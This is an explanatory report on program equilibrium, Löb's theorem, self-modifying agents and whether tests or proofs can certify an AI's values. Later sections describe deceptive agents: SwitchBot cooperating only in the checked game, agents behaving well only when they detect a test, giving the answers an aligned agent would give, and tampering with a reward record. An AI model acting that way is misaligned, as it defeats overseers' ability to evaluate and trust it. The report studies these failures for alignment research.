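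The proof uses the line of worlds, where a box can change only once, from true to false. A modal agent's formulas contain finitely many boxes, so its move can change only finitely many times. An agent called PerseveranceBot takes advantage of this by playing at each world the move that would have won at the previous world.

Suppose PerseveranceBot is Player 1 and starts with heads. Player 2's agent plays tails if it proves that Player 1 plays heads, and otherwise plays heads.

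| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2's agent | tails | tails | heads | heads | heads |
| PerseveranceBot | heads | tails | tails | heads | heads |

Once Player 2's agent settles on heads, PerseveranceBot matches it from the next world on and wins.

PerseveranceBot is not a modal agent, because it never stops adjusting. But a version that stops after a fixed number of worlds is a modal agent, and for any finite set of agents, it beats them all if that number is large enough. If Player 2's designer picks an agent at random, some finite set of agents accounts for at least 99% of the probability, so Player 1's designer can win at least 99% of the time. Player 2's designer can do the same to Player 1. In an equilibrium, both would have to win at least 99% of the time, which is impossible.

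### What randomisation restores

Mennen also considers agents that can randomise. Such an agent uses what it can prove about the other players' probabilities to choose from a finite list of mixed strategies (probability distributions over moves). Every game then trivially has an equilibrium, because each designer can submit an agent that plays its part in an ordinary Nash equilibrium and ignores everyone else's code. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these agents are two DefectBots.

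A stronger theorem generalises FairBot. Suppose some plan would make at least one player better off than in the equilibrium and nobody worse off. Each agent plays its part in this plan if it proves that the others will play theirs, and otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy. By Löb's theorem, all the agents follow the plan. If one designer submits an agent that doesn't follow the plan, the others play their equilibrium strategies, and that designer gains nothing.

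This works when each designer submits one particular agent, but some games reward designers who pick their agents at random. Suppose a lone defector in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 6 points instead of 3. Two cooperators still get 2 each, but if a fair coin decides which player exploits the other, each gets 3 on average. Mennen shows that in a game of this kind, designers can get the same effect without a shared coin. One designer picks an agent at random, and the other designer's agent works out which one it is facing and responds accordingly. This can be an equilibrium, but only if the ranks of the agents the designers might pick have no upper limit.

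Proofs don't stop some players from colluding against another. In another of Mennen's examples, three pirates have ten gold coins, and each proposes a way to divide them. If two proposals match, the pirates divide the coins that way. Otherwise, they throw the coins overboard. Whatever the three pirates do, two of them could both do better by agreeing to take the third one's share. This remains true if the pirates submit modal agents, with or without randomisation.

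### One sentence about a whole class of games

Instead of adding games to the certificate one at a time, a designer could try to prove a general sentence:

for every game g in the class G, the opponent's act in g meets condition S(g).

Stating this as a sentence of arithmetic requires a formula that picks out exactly the games in G and a specification of S(g), the set of acceptable acts in each game g. A single finite proof then has to cover every game in G, even if there are infinitely many.

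The argument that two FairBots cooperate extends to such classes. This sketch of the extension is original, but it differs little from the published derivation. Let C stand for any act that meets S(g), and let each program cooperate in game g if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it in *every* game in G. Let E be the sentence "both programs cooperate in every game in G".

1. If PA proves E, it also proves that each program cooperates in every game in G.
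2. Each program's search then succeeds, whichever game it is playing, so both cooperate in every game and E is true.
3. PA can work this out from the two programs' code, so it proves □E → E.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves E.

These programs are much stricter than FairBot. If an opponent would defect in even one game in G, however obscure, the program defects against it in all of them. Adding a game to G can only reduce the number of opponents the program cooperates with.

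The two designers also have to agree on S. This is easy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where only one act counts as cooperation, but Barasz and colleagues point out that other games have several outcomes that could count. Suppose two programs have to divide $10. One designer accepts only an even split, while the other accepts only a $6 to $4 split in their own favour. Neither program finds a proof that the other will accept its terms. Barasz and colleagues note that the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot turn any finite game into a coordination or bargaining game, but don't indicate how to resolve it.

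### Lists, families and open-ended worlds

If G is a finite list, the general sentence is a conjunction of one claim per game. A prover can prove each claim separately and combine the proofs. PrudentBot does this for a list of two games.

An infinite family of cases with a parameter, such as the size of a payoff or a proof budget, requires a general argument. Critch's theorem gives one for the claim that FairBot_k cooperates with its copy for all k above some threshold. But a theory that can prove a claim for each member of a family can't always prove it for the whole family. For example, PA can prove for each particular k that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot, but proving this for all k at once takes PA+1.

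A family can also consist of matches against every possible opponent. For example, PA+1 can prove that no program ever defects against FairBot_k while FairBot_k cooperates with it, because if such a program existed, PA would prove both that it cooperates and that it defects.

This short proof covers infinitely many opponents. Barasz and colleagues suggest an agent that would use such proofs. It cooperates with an opponent Y if some formal system proves both that Y cooperates with it and that Y is unexploitable, assuming that another system is consistent. This test is more thorough than PrudentBot's and would catch the program that cooperates with every program except one with DefectBot's exact text. Barasz and colleagues leave open whether there is a tractable way to study agents whose rules refer to all other agents.

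In an open-ended world, however, nobody can write the formula for G. An AI agent that negotiates contracts may face any proposal, in circumstances its designers never described. The designers can only prove things about a model of the world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) observes that an agent that acts on proofs has to start from assumed probabilities for the environments it might be in. These probabilities are arbitrary, so the agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistical estimates.

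Some theorems apply to a very broad range of environments but guarantee less about each one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) covers agents that interact repeatedly in any computable environment, without knowing which one it is. The agents use Thompson sampling, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act as if it were true. Their play converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium. This is a long-run result, so it guarantees nothing about a particular round, and constant mutual defection is also an equilibrium.

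### Rice's theorem

Even when G has a formula, someone has to find the proof. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can settle such questions correctly for every program. The theorem covers any property that concerns what programs do rather than how their text looks, as long as some programs have the property and others don't.

The same difficulty arises for programs that always make a move, as FairBot_k does, although the usual proof involves programs that may run forever. Suppose the games in an infinite class are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an algorithm V could always determine whether a program cooperates in all of them.

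1. Take any program M. Write a program Q that runs M for n steps when it plays game n. Q defects if M has stopped by then, and otherwise cooperates.
2. Q cooperates in every game exactly when M never stops.
3. V could therefore tell us, for any program M, whether M ever stops.
4. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, so V doesn't exist.

The argument fails for a finite list of games, because V could run Q in each of them. It also doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to analyze. For example, it is easy to prove that DefectBot defects in every game.

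Some recent papers apply similar reasoning to AI systems that change their own code. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) studies the relation between an agent and a proposed modification rather than a property of one program. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because the second would need a supervisor too, and so on without end.

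### Programs that carry their own proofs

A buyer of software can ask the seller to supply a proof with the program, and refuse any program that comes without a valid one. Computer scientists call this *proof-carrying code*. The buyer doesn't need an algorithm that can judge every program. The seller, who knows why the program works, does the hard work of finding the proof, and the buyer only has to check it.

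Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar rule for systems that inspect and modify themselves. If every modification has to carry a proof, people can prove properties of the whole system even as its code changes.

This also weakens the argument about endless supervisors. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment* assumes that each supervisor is also a general-purpose program that modifies itself, but a proof checker can be a short program that never changes. The supervised system would need a new proof after each modification, but nobody would need to certify the checker again.

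Proof-carrying code doesn't get around Rice's theorem completely, because it rejects some programs that behave well. Suppose a program cooperates in game n unless the nth possible text is a PA proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, the program always cooperates. PA can prove that it cooperates in any particular game, but not that it cooperates in every game, so a buyer who accepts only PA proofs will reject it.

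This may be a small loss, since few people would want to write such a program, and designers can choose code that is easier to verify. But a buyer may also have to turn down a much more ordinary kind of program, one that decides what to do by checking proofs in the same proof system the buyer uses.

### The Löbian obstacle

A wide enough range of situations may include some where an agent rewrites its own code or builds another agent to act for it. A certificate for the whole range then has to cover what the new agent does as well. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in 2013. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced their paper, describes "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

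Suppose agent A takes an action only if PA proves that the action is safe. A is considering whether to build agent B, which follows the same rule. It seems that A should approve, since B is as careful as A. Let p be the sentence "action a is safe", where a is something B might do.

1. PA can prove from B's code that B does a only if PA proves p. In symbols, B does a only if □p.
2. To conclude that a is safe if B does it, A needs □p → p.
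3. A needs this for every action that B might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □p → p only if it already proves p.

A can therefore use this argument only if it can prove in advance that every action B might consider is safe. If PA is sound and some of those actions are dangerous, A can't prove this, even though B would never take the dangerous ones. An agent can't prove in general that whatever an equally powerful agent proves safe really is safe. This limit is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

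A could avoid the obstacle by predicting exactly what B would do and proving those actions safe, but then A would have to do B's reasoning itself. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "Vingean Principle", which requires a theory of trust to work even when the first agent can't predict what the second will do.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) derive the obstacle for a more detailed agent. A part of the agent that isn't fully trusted suggests an action and supplies a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as that of a default action. The agent checks the proof and takes the default action if the proof fails. This design works well for ordinary actions, but the agent can't justify replacing itself with a new version that uses the same proof system.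 They show that the obstacle also affects the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposed program, which rewrites its own code whenever it proves the change would be an improvement.

Giving an agent an axiom that everything its own proof system proves is true would make that system inconsistent. The axiom implies □p → p for every statement p, and when p is a contradiction, this means that the system is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a system that proves its own consistency is inconsistent, so the agent could prove that any action is safe, whether or not it is.

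Fallenstein and Soares also give an informal example of what goes wrong, which they call the *procrastination paradox*. An agent wants a button to be pressed, but doesn't care when or by whom. It reasons that if it does nothing now, its later self will either press the button or find a proof that the button will still get pressed. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent that can't trust its later self's proofs has to press the button now.

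### Why the same theorem helps FairBot

Critch regards the failure of self-trust and the cooperation of two FairBots as the same phenomenon. In both cases, Löb's theorem turns a proof of □p → p into a proof of p. The cases differ in whether the agents can prove □p → p.

| | Two FairBots | An agent and its successor |
|---|---|---|
| The sentence p | both programs cooperate | action a is safe |
| Why p should be true if PA proves it | both programs respond to the proof by cooperating | PA is sound |
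| Can PA prove □p → p? | yes, from the programs' code | only if it already proves p |

If the condition S(g) in a certificate for many games requires the opponent to output C, two programs can make it true by acting on a proof of it, as two FairBots do when they cooperate. If S(g) instead requires the opponent's output to cause no harm, acting on a proof can't make it true, just as proving that a bridge will hold doesn't strengthen the bridge. Each program then needs some other reason to trust the other's proofs.

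An agent with a stronger proof system has such a reason. PA+1 can't prove everything that PA's soundness implies, but it can prove that PA is right whenever PA proves a sentence of the form "for every n, this program passes test n", provided that the program always stops and an algorithm can check each test. If the sentence were false, the program would fail some test, PA could prove this failure by listing the steps, and PA would be inconsistent. But two agents can't check each other this way, because they can't both have the stronger system.

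### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest remedy is to let each successor use a weaker system than the agent that builds it. Fallenstein and Soares describe a sequence of theories that starts with T₀, a standard set theory. Each later theory adds axioms stating that whatever the previous theory proves is true. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, which can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in this way.

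Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each theory can prove that certain kinds of theorems of the next are true, so the rewrites never have to stop. This guarantee covers only theorems of the form "for every ℓ, ψ(ℓ)", where an algorithm can check ψ(ℓ) for each particular ℓ, such as "for every time ℓ, the AI has not destroyed the world by ℓ". A certificate for a class of games also has this form if an algorithm can check which games belong to G and whether the opponent's act in each game meets S(g). The statement that someone will press the button at some time does not have this form.

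A proof budget is another solution in principle. For any fixed k, if B considers only proofs of up to k symbols, PA can prove that whatever B proves is true. But A would need an exponentially long argument that goes through all the reasoning B could do.

*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests forbidding the second agent to act, so that it only helps the first one find proofs. The first agent can then check each proof and doesn't need to trust the second. For an agent that rewrites itself, this could mean leaving some parts of its code permanently off limits. But the first agent has to approve every action, so it may slow down a second agent that is much faster.

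One can also change the logic of belief so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) describes agents whose beliefs are consistent but who don't always know whether they know something. This removes internal necessitation, the step from □p to □□p, which the proof of Löb's theorem uses. Such agents would also lose the usual argument for cooperation between FairBots. They might still be able to use Payor's lemma, whose proof needs only necessitation and distribution. But provability in PA has all three properties, so "believes" can't mean "has a PA proof" for these agents.

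Demski and colleagues replace proofs with probabilities, for which Löb's theorem doesn't hold. Their agents use updateless decision theory, which recommends the action the agent would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in. One version chooses a policy for all situations in a single step. Demski and colleagues prove that this agent never strictly prefers to modify itself if its results depend only on what it does, not on how its code works. They find this result unsatisfying because an agent that plans everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

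Another version of the agent decides what to do in each situation separately. To prove the same result for this version, they assume that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions also looks at least as good when the agent considers it separately. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good, and they try to replace it with weaker ones. Using probabilities doesn't automatically prevent procrastination either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier system, which Christiano and others designed to avoid the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities, lets an agent put off pressing the button forever in almost the same way.

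## Whether conduct shows an agent's values

Even if a proof covered an opponent's conduct in every game on some list, the opponent could still do anything in other games, and a designer can easily write a program that exploits this.

### A program that cooperates only where someone checks

If programs received a description of the game along with the opponent's code, a program called SwitchBot could follow FairBot's rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma and pursue another aim in every other game.

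```
SwitchBot(X, game):
    if game is the Prisoner's Dilemma:
        if PA proves "X cooperates with SwitchBot in this game":
            output C
        otherwise:
            output D
    otherwise:
        do whatever brings SwitchBot's owner the most money
```

FairBot and SwitchBot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Write SB for SwitchBot, and let all the moves below be moves in that game.

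1. PA proves SB(FB) = C ↔ □[FB(SB) = C]. SwitchBot's first line only compares two short texts, so PA can easily prove which branch runs.
2. By FairBot's definition, PA proves FB(SB) = C ↔ □[SB(FB) = C].
3. Two FairBots satisfy the same pair of equivalences, so by Löb's theorem PA proves that both programs cooperate.

PrudentBot also cooperates with SwitchBot. PA+1 proves that SwitchBot defects against DefectBot, for the same reason that FairBot does, and PA can check this proof. SwitchBot therefore passes the DefectBot test, and it passes the cooperation test by Löb's theorem.

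Neither proof uses the last line of SwitchBot's code. With a proof budget, this line matters only because it makes the code longer. A FairBot whose budget grows with the length of its opponent's code can still accept SwitchBot, as long as the first branch is easy to analyse.

If FairBot refused every opponent with a second branch, it would reject almost every useful agent, because they need code for other situations. If SwitchBot's last line gave the owner's money to a hospital instead, FairBot would prove the same sentence about it. Checking a longer list of games doesn't help either, because the designer can change SwitchBot's first line to "if game is on the list". This works even for a certificate that covers an infinite class of games, if an algorithm can check which games belong to the class. The designer can then make the agent deviate outside the class in ways that can't be detected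 from the certificate.

### What passing a test leaves open

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves a similar result for people who test an agent without reading its code. Suppose two hypotheses about an agent's values predict the same behaviour throughout a test and different behaviour elsewhere. Each possible test result is then equally likely under both hypotheses, so no result can favour one over the other.

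The theorem assumes that the test covers finitely many interactions, that the agent can respond to signs that it is being tested, and that two such hypotheses exist. The conclusion follows almost entirely from the last assumption, which SwitchBot shows is easy to satisfy. The argument also applies to proofs that cover infinitely many games, since it requires only that the two hypotheses agree on whatever the evidence covers.

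Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with an agent that has to cross a grid without stepping in lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but appear only half the time after the test. One agent avoids lava everywhere. Another relies on the guardrails to find its way and gets lost without them. A third aims to take as few steps as possible and risks a short cut through the lava when it sees few guardrails. All three pass the test. Even after the test, the second agent's failures could look like evidence of a bad aim, although it is only incompetent.

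An agent can behave differently in a test only if it can tell that it is in one. Santos-Grueiro derives a bound on the difference, V ≤ √(2I). V is the largest difference between any response's probability in the test and its probability outside it, and I is the information, in nats, that the agent has about whether it is in a test. If I is 0.005, V is at most 0.1. If the agent always knows whether it is in a test and both cases are equally likely, I is about 0.69 and the bound is 1.18, which rules out nothing because two probabilities never differ by more than 1. Testers can try to disguise a test, but people who want a program to play the Prisoner's Dilemma have to tell it which game it is playing.

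### A complete policy fits many aims

If the list included every situation the agent could face, the certificate would give its complete *policy*, the rule that assigns an action to each situation. SwitchBot would then have no unlisted situation in which to behave differently. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that even a complete policy doesn't determine what the agent wants.

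An agent's policy can be modelled as the result of a *reward function* and a *planner*. The reward function assigns a number to each action in each situation, and represents the agent's aims. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and represents how the agent reasons, including its mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, not the reward function or the planner.

Each charitable fund can spend money on the climate or on cleaning its own streets. Suppose one fund's whole policy is to give to the climate if it has a proof that the other fund will do so, and otherwise to clean its streets. All three rows of the table produce this policy.

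| Planner | Climate, with proof | Streets, with proof | Climate, no proof | Streets, no proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| picks the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| follows the fixed policy and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the fund wants to do exactly what it does. In the second, it wants to do the opposite but always acts against that wish. In the third, it wants nothing. The planner in the third row would produce the same policy with any reward function, including one that gives the highest reward for bankrupting the other fund. We therefore can't use a policy to rule out any reward function unless we know something about the planner.

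Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the second and third rows, even though they seem perverse. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the planner and the reward function. We can compute the policy from any such description in one short step, so the description can't be much simpler than the policy itself. The three pairs in the table add only a few lines to the policy, so they are all close to the minimum. Realistic explanations have no clear advantage over their opposites either. If a planner and reward function explain a policy, we can reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back, which gives the same policy and adds very little length.

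These results depend on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, as a conjecture, that realistic accounts of human aims are more complex than the degenerate ones.

People do infer each other's aims, often successfully. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about reasonable behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Those assumptions may not suit an unfamiliar program.

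However, their theorem applies to an observer who sees only a policy. Two programs can have the same policy and very different code, so the theorem does not settle whether someone who reads the code could identify a program's aims.

### If the planner is known

Assuming that the agent plans perfectly rules out the odd explanations in the table, but some ambiguity remains. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes this ambiguity for environments in which each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability. It identifies exactly which changes to a reward function leave different kinds of evidence unchanged.

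For example, suppose an agent can press a button that sends a parcel to town A or town B with equal probability. If it doesn't press, it gets a reward of 0. One agent gets a reward of 1 whichever town receives the parcel. Another gets 101 if the parcel goes to A and −99 if it goes to B. Pressing the button gives each agent an average reward of 1, so both press it.

| Chance of town A | Average for the first agent | Average for the second agent |
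|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | 1 | 21 |
| 40% | 1 | −19 |

If the chance of town A falls to 40%, the second agent stops pressing the button, though at 50% its conduct was indistinguishable from the first agent's.

Skalse and colleagues prove a much more general version. Some kinds of evidence from the old environment, including the policy of a perfect planner, are compatible with any average rewards for actions in the new environment wherever its probabilities differ from the old ones. The result requires rewards that can depend on where an action leads, as in the parcel example. Evidence from several environments can reduce the ambiguity. Watching both agents at 50% and at 40% would be enough to tell them apart.

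The same paper explains that ambiguity about a reward function is harmless for a particular use if all the reward functions that fit the evidence give the same result in that use. Someone who only needs the parcels sent at 50%, for example, doesn't need to know which agent is pressing the button.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish imitating an agent from understanding what it wants. An inferred reward function can help with imitation without matching the agent's true intentions, but the match is crucial for understanding. They also point out that any realistic model of how people's preferences lead to their actions will be partly wrong, so it is important to know whether a small error in that model produces a small or large error in the inferred preferences.

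### A short test that verifies alignment

Brown, Schneider and colleagues prove a much more encouraging result in *Value Alignment Verification* (2020). They call an agent aligned with a person if its policy is the best possible under that person's reward function, and they look for a test that all aligned agents and no others pass.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the agent is rational, meaning that it always chooses an action that is best by its own reward function, and that this function is a weighted sum of features the tester knows. The tester then only has to find out whether the agent's weights lie in a certain region.

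One example is a grid in which the tester's reward is 50 for reaching a green cell, -1 for each white cell and -50 for each blue cell. An agent with the same features has its own weights for the three colors. Each comparison between a good action and a bad one gives an inequality that these weights must satisfy. The tester can check all the inequalities for this grid by asking whether the agent prefers going to the green cell over wandering through more white cells, and whether it prefers white cells to blue ones. Any rational agent that answers yes to both questions is aligned on this grid.

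Another theorem covers infinitely many environments, which share the same states and reward function but may differ in their available actions and in where those actions lead. If the tester can design environments and ask for the agent's complete policy in each, two such requests are enough to verify that a rational agent is aligned, to within a chosen margin, in all the environments the theorem covers.

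This doesn't contradict the negative results. The assumption that the agent is rational fixes the planner, which rules out the strange rows in the table about the charitable fund. Brown and colleagues also define rewards over states, so their theorem doesn't cover an agent whose reward for sending a parcel depends on both the button press and the destination in a way that averages out. And they only have to check whether the agent's reward function leads to good enough policies, not recover the function exactly.

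In a simulated driving task, the best tests classified agents with 100% accuracy when a computer stood in for the person. One of these tests used only six questions. A pilot study with real people's preferences produced a test with 72% accuracy.

Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can verify exact alignment without an assumption about how the agent chooses. Their proof uses an agent that acts at random. If each question has two options and only one is right, this agent passes ten questions with probability 1/1024. This is a weak obstacle for most purposes, since the tester can make the chance of error as small as they like by asking more questions. It also doesn't affect a tester who can read the code and see that the agent acts at random.

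### An agent that wants to pass

The assumptions are much less plausible for an agent trying to deceive the tester, and Brown and colleagues don't present their test as a defence against one. The comparison in the table is original to this report.

| What the test needs | How a deceptive agent can break it |
|---|---|
| one reward function in every environment | follow the tester's aims in the test and its own elsewhere |
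| features that the tester knows | care about something the tester has no feature for |
| true answers about weights or preferences | give the answers an aligned agent would give |

SwitchBot is an example of the first row. Its owner could also describe it as perfectly rational, with a reward function that includes the feature "this is a test", in which case the tester's list of features would be incomplete. Brown and colleagues defend the assumption of shared features by noting that robots can detect when they lack a feature and ask people about it. This helps with a robot that is trying to understand its tester, but doesn't protect against one that hides a feature.

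Assuming that the agent is rational, which was supposed to make the test reliable, makes the problem of false answers worse. Suppose an agent wants to reach the blue cells and will be allowed onto the grid only if it passes the test. It will never get there if it reports its true preferences, so a rational agent would say that it prefers white cells to blue ones.

A tester who can read the code could ask for a proof that the answers come from the same reward function that controls the agent's actions. The test would then need only a couple of questions, but the proof would have to cover how the agent makes every decision.

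### Agents with a utility function in their code

Some agents are designed to make their values easier to identify. FairBot's code contains no utility function, but other proof-based agents, such as *modal UDT* (updateless decision theory), can contain an explicit ranking of outcomes and search for the action with the best provable result.

```
for each outcome u, from best to worst:
    for each action a:
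        if PA proves "if this agent takes a, the outcome is u":
            take a
take the default action
```

*From halting oracles to modal logic* describes how to translate programs like this into formulas of provability logic, where their outputs can be worked out in the same way as matches between modal agents. (A halting oracle is an imaginary device that tells a program whether any given computation ever stops.) In a comment on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (cousin_it, 2017), Benya Fallenstein points out that this allows UDT and modal agents to be compared in one framework.

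If PA is sound and the agent takes an action because of a proof, it gets the outcome named in the proof. Someone who reads the agent's whole program therefore learns that the agent will choose the best outcome it can prove it can bring about. This applies to every decision problem the agent faces, including ones the reader has never thought of. Of the agents discussed so far, this one comes closest to having certified values.

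But the ranking is over outcomes as the program defines them. If the top outcome is "the number stored in this account record is as high as possible", the agent may alter the record without earning any money. No proof in arithmetic can establish what the program's symbols refer to, so the reader has to know that from another source.

The ranking also has to control what the agent does. SwitchBot's designer could insert a modal UDT agent with an admirable ranking into one branch and leave the last line unchanged. An algorithm can check whether a ranking appears in a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* gives a similar example, checking whether a machine has at most 100 states. But whether the ranking governs everything the program does is a question about behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies.

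*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) responds to this difficulty by arguing that an AI system's architecture should guarantee alignment, instead of alignment being imposed on an arbitrary system afterwards. Designers could apply this idea to proof-based agents by agreeing on one standard program with a blank for the ranking. A reader would then only need to check that the rest of the program matches the standard. This suggestion is original, but it brings back CliqueBot's weakness, because an agent with the same ranking and a slightly different program would fail the check.

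### Proofs about actions the agent doesn't take

An agent can act against its ranking even if the ranking is exactly what it seems and controls every action. Suppose an agent prefers more money and can take either $5 or $10. A careless version of this agent looks for a proof of a sentence comparing the two actions, then takes the action with the higher payoff in that sentence. Let S be the sentence "if I take $5, I get $5, and if I take $10, I get $0", and suppose the agent checks S before any other comparison.

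1. If PA proves S, the agent takes the $5.
2. The first half of S is then true, because the agent gets $5. The second half is true as well, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and an implication with a false first half is true.
3. PA can work this out from the code, so it proves □S → S.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves S.

The agent therefore finds a proof of S and takes the $5. Everything it has proved is true, but the proof about the $10 is *spurious*. It holds only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it gives no information about what would happen if the agent did.

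The modal UDT program avoids this mistake by starting with the best outcome. It first checks whether PA proves, for either action, that taking it leads to $10. PA proves this for taking the $10 directly from the rules of the problem. If PA also proved it for taking the $5, the agent might take the $5 and get only $5, so PA would have proved something false. The agent therefore takes the $10 if PA is sound. An untested proposal in *a closer look at modal bargaining agents* goes further by leaving the action out of the sentence to be proved, so that the agent acts on a proof about its utility alone.

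Both versions of the agent have the same ranking, but one takes $5 and the other takes $10. To predict the agent's conduct, a reader has to examine how it searches as well as how it ranks outcomes. Someone who saw only the careless agent's choice would wrongly conclude that it preferred $5. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, except that here the code shows which part of the behaviour comes from the aim and which from the planner. Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* also treats decision theory and value specification as separate problems.

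### Revealing values on condition

An agent may not want to reveal its aims to someone who could exploit them. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, study agents that can commit to disclosing private information on a condition, for example that the other agent's program commits to using it only as agreed.

The main example is a dispute between two countries over territory. Country 2 may have a strong or a weak army, and country 1 can't tell which. If country 1 thinks the army is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong country 2 goes to war. Inspectors could find out how strong the army is, but they would also learn which of two sites is country 2's weak point. Suppose country 1 would gain one unit from a surprise attack on the weak site and lose two from an attack on the other. If it had to guess, it would lose half a unit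 on average, so it doesn't attack. After an inspection, it would attack the weak site and gain one unit. Country 2 therefore refuses the inspection, and the countries may fight a war that both wanted to avoid.

With conditional disclosure, country 2 lets the inspectors in only if country 1's program commits to making a fair offer and not attacking the weak point. Di Giovanni and Clifton prove a *folk theorem*, a general result about which outcomes can be equilibria. They show that any achievable outcome, including an efficient one, can be an equilibrium if each player expects at least as much as it could get if all the others punished it without revealing their information.

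They also construct programs that do this in practice, using GroundedFairBot's random stopping rule with a small probability ε. A player who switches to another program gains at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the highest payoff in the game, or about 2% of that payoff when ε = 0.01.

A player's private information can include what the player wants. Suppose a seller values a painting at $80 and a buyer values it at $100. If each reveals its valuation on condition that they split the difference, they trade at $90. Earlier work by Françoise Forges allowed conditional commitments but no verified disclosure, so it had to exclude agreements that gave a player a reason to lie about its private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton can include them because they assume that nobody can disclose anything false. Without that assumption, the buyer could claim to value the painting at $82 and pay only $81.

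Assuming truthful disclosure is reasonable for some kinds of information, such as the number of tanks an army has, which inspectors can check. They have no similar way to check how much a buyer wants a painting. If the buyer is a program, its utility function is the obvious evidence, but the seller has to know that this function controls the program's actions. Di Giovanni and Clifton acknowledge a version of this problem when they say that an agent would have to demonstrate that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. Their theorem describes what agents could achieve if their values were verified, but doesn't explain how to verify them.

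Sharing code creates another difficulty, because the other side may be able to read an agent's private information in it. Di Giovanni and Clifton suggest that agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's full code and report only the agreed actions and disclosures, and the box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out anything else. This would protect private information, but the agents outside the box would still have to do what their copies said they would.

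### What a bargain needs

One view is that two agents with rival values can make a deal without learning each other's values, as long as each can verify what the other will do under its terms. Barasz and colleagues likewise define a good agent by its conduct. Being unexploitable protects an agent whatever its opponent wants. Di Giovanni and Clifton also assume self-interested agents and ask how well they can still cooperate. None of these researchers claims that values never matter, and the more general view is an inference from how their results work.

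Many different aims could lie behind an opponent's certified cooperation. This ambiguity is harmless by the criterion that Skalse and colleagues use, because all of those aims lead to the same action in the game and so give the other player the same payoff. When two charitable funds both give to climate causes, for example, proof of each other's values would not increase either fund's payoff.

Agents can also benefit from not asking about each other's values. An agent that dealt only with others who shared its values would miss most of the deals worth making, since agents usually need a binding agreement because their aims conflict. Revealing private information can also be dangerous, as the example of the country with the weak point shows.

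This view depends on the terms covering everything the other party could do to affect the result. SwitchBot is a good partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma if the two players have no other dealings.

### What trust with unforeseen power needs

The opposing view applies to decisions about whether to admit an agent to a group, deploy it widely or give it powers whose uses nobody can list in advance. Santos-Grueiro argues that good behaviour in a test shows only that an agent complies under that test's conditions, and that stronger conclusions would need evidence about its internal workings. Brown and colleagues start from the principle that people should be able to be sure an AI system's goals and behaviour will match human values throughout its operation. Skalse and Abate also consider an agent's true intentions crucial when the purpose is to learn what it wants.

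Suppose one of the charitable funds is so pleased with the climate agreement that it lets the other control its next $10,000. The second fund would get 20,000 units of value by giving this money to the climate and 30,000 by cleaning its own streets, so it cleans its streets, and the first fund gets nothing. The proof in the original game was correct and covered everything the first fund needed to know at the time, but the first fund was wrong to rely on it for a decision in which the second fund's preferences determine the result.

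A defender of the first view could reply that the first fund only needs to know what the second fund will do with the money, not what it values. This is partly right, and the example of the $5 and the $10 shows that knowing the second fund's values wouldn't be enough to predict what it will do. But nobody can list every situation in which the second fund might have to make a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that a reward function is usually a much shorter and more robust description of a task than a policy. Knowing an agent's aims and how it plans lets people predict its conduct in situations they haven't listed, so certified values matter here as a way of certifying future conduct.

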